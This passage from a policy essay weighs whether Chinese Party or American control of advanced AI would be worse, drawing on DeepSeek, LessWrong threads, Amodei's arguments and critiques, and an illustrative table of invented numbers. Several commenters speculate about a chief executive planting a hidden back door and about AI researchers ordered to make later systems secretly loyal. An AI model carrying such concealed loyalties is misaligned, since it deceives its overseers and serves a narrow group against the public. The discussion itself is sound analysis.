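They would also be under pressure to let it run. Large Chinese companies rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models after its success in early 2025, with official encouragement, and Shih expects Beijing to help DeepSeek find chips. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, expects AI to equal him within a year at the specialised programming he loves. He keeps working on it because if he stopped, other companies would build the same thing and his career would still end.

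Another risk is that nobody passes on the warning. Officials hid a real danger in Wuhan and detained harmless people in Xinjiang, in both cases partly to protect themselves. An official who can shut down DeepSeek could likewise hide a real danger or act against a harmless system, depending on which mistake his superiors punish. If he stops a national champion for a week and finds nothing wrong, his successor will probably be slower to act.

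In an older forum thread started by DMMF, one commenter thought China might be a better steward of global safety than the United States. Another, who had spent almost ten years in China, called China's restraint sour grapes, since a country far behind loses nothing by sounding careful. That objection is somewhat weaker now that Chinese models are much closer to the best and official warnings about loss of control have become more specific. But the rules that companies must obey still mostly concern content.

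Even if the caution argument is right, it is reassuring only about accidents, because more effective controls on an AI also make it more completely serve whoever holds those controls.

### Why should American control be better?

The LessWrong discussion began in April 2025 with a post by a user called Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese. He asked whether anyone had written down a justification for the view, which many people in AI take for granted, that AGI controlled by the American government would be better than AGI controlled by the Party. He remarked that China's governing class seemed more intelligent than America's.

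Erich Grunewald answered that Chinese censorship would make it harder for the world to learn about accidents and reckless decisions. American voters, courts, journalists and nonprofits could also push for better rules, or stop someone who tried to seize power with an early AGI. Wagner added that China had far fewer people working on the dangers of superintelligence and asked whether anyone had ever resigned from a Chinese laboratory in protest. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, cited a 2024 report that counted almost 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI.

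The user sanyer doubted that American checks on power would survive once one group in the country had its own superintelligence. Mako yass thought a plot to keep AGI from the public was unlikely, since it would need many researchers who trusted one another completely and were willing to do something plainly illegal. He found a single chief executive with a hidden back door more plausible. Sanyer replied that the researchers might themselves be AIs, ordered to make later systems secretly loyal to their boss.

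Each could be right about a different stage of AI development. While building a powerful system still takes thousands of people, an American engineer can go to a newspaper or a judge, and a Chinese engineer would take a far greater risk by doing the same. Once the system can do the work of those thousands, the American advantage depends on what the engineers, newspapers and judges achieved beforehand.

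Others questioned American intentions. Thane Ruthenis argued that earlier administrations might have kept behaving democratically out of habit, even with superintelligence, but that Donald Trump's was much more willing to push the limits. In reply to a similar worry, a commenter called Afterimage said that Trump would at least leave office within four years. Ben said that Americans tend to think their values are right for everyone, while a Chinese government might be content to leave foreigners to ways it considers inferior. He preferred the American values but thought they made world domination more likely.

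Amodei makes the most developed case for preferring the democracies. He ranks four possible abusers of powerful AI: the Party, then democracies that are strong in AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies, including his own. He puts the Party first because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He fears that whoever gets ahead may stay ahead, since each generation of AI can help build the next. He would therefore refuse to sell China chips or chipmaking machines, and would arm the democracies with AI.

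He would also bar democracies from using it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens. He wants them to be very cautious about autonomous weapons, because a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) turns this case into two scenarios: in one America has a commanding lead, and in the other China has caught up. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* notes that the second scenario results in "authoritarian AI leadership", and accuses Anthropic of holding its beliefs like a religion. A tie is not a Chinese lead, but the Party could still do most of what Amodei fears inside China with a tie.

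In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and that the right restrictions could widen America's lead over the next three to five years. He also wanted China's cooperation in slowing AI down. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes a Chinese technology commentator, Xiang Ligang, who called this position contradictory and self-interested. Both sources are slightly less credible because Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and the Global Times belongs to the Party. Amodei's two aims do conflict, but countries can pursue both, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they built weapons against each other while negotiating limits on them.

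Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Bauschard also asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination, since wars also depend on factories, energy and allies, and questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant.

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that a government's treatment of its own people does not make it a threat to others, and that Amodei himself expects Chinese people to suffer most. China's conduct abroad partly supports this objection, since the Party has mostly punished foreigners over matters concerning China. But about one person in six is Chinese, so a permanent tyranny confined to China would still be among the worst things that could happen. Garrison Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei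 Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that an American victory in this race would hardly be democratic either, because nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people.

In June 2026 a LessWrong writer from a country allied with the United States considered many of these points and ended up ambivalent. The writer was impressed by Shih's account of the brakes, and also cited China's refusal of some Nvidia chips and its court rulings for workers replaced by AI as signs that Beijing would slow down for other goals. Those are weak signs, because Beijing refused the chips to help its own chip industry and the judges were applying an old labour law. The writer's better point was that they had found no study in which Chinese models were unusually good at lying, although people often say that training AI to censor itself will teach it to deceive. The writer concluded that China would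 probably not win, and that the outcome would not be much worse if it did.

### The same two futures, counted three ways

People who agree about the facts can still judge a future controlled by the Party differently, because they count different things. The numbers below are invented to show how.

Suppose that under Party control people live fairly well, at 68 on a welfare scale from 0 to 100, but the world reaches only 4% of the value it could have had. Under American control, there is an equal chance that power stays divided, with welfare at 80 and 30% of the attainable value, or that a small group seizes it, with welfare at 50 and 3% of the value. Suppose also that, because the Party is more cautious, the risk of a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value is 20% under its control, compared with 30% under American control.

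| What one counts | Party control | American control |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 20% | 30% |
| Average welfare if there is no catastrophe | 68 | 65 |
| Share of attainable value if there is no catastrophe | 4% | 16.5% |
| Expected welfare, counting catastrophe as zero | 54.4 | 45.5 |
| Expected share of attainable value | 3.2% | 11.6% |

Someone who cares about ordinary welfare or avoiding catastrophe would choose the Party here, while someone who shares OscarD's concern for the best possible futures would choose the Americans by a wide margin.

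Suppose that racing and hidden bad news raise the Party's risk to 40%. Its expected welfare falls to 40.8, below the American figure, so the first person now prefers the American side. The second person prefers the American side whatever the Party's risk, because even a perfectly safe Party would reach only 4%. That preference depends on the guess that a divided world would achieve 30% of what is possible. If it would achieve only 5%, the American share before accounting for the risk of catastrophe drops to 4%, the same as the Party's, and the Party comes out ahead under the original risk estimates.

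Governments rarely get to choose between these two columns. Export controls, for example, might mean China builds a given system twelve months after the United States instead of six. The extra six months help only if someone uses them, perhaps to test the system properly or to negotiate with Beijing about who may give it orders.
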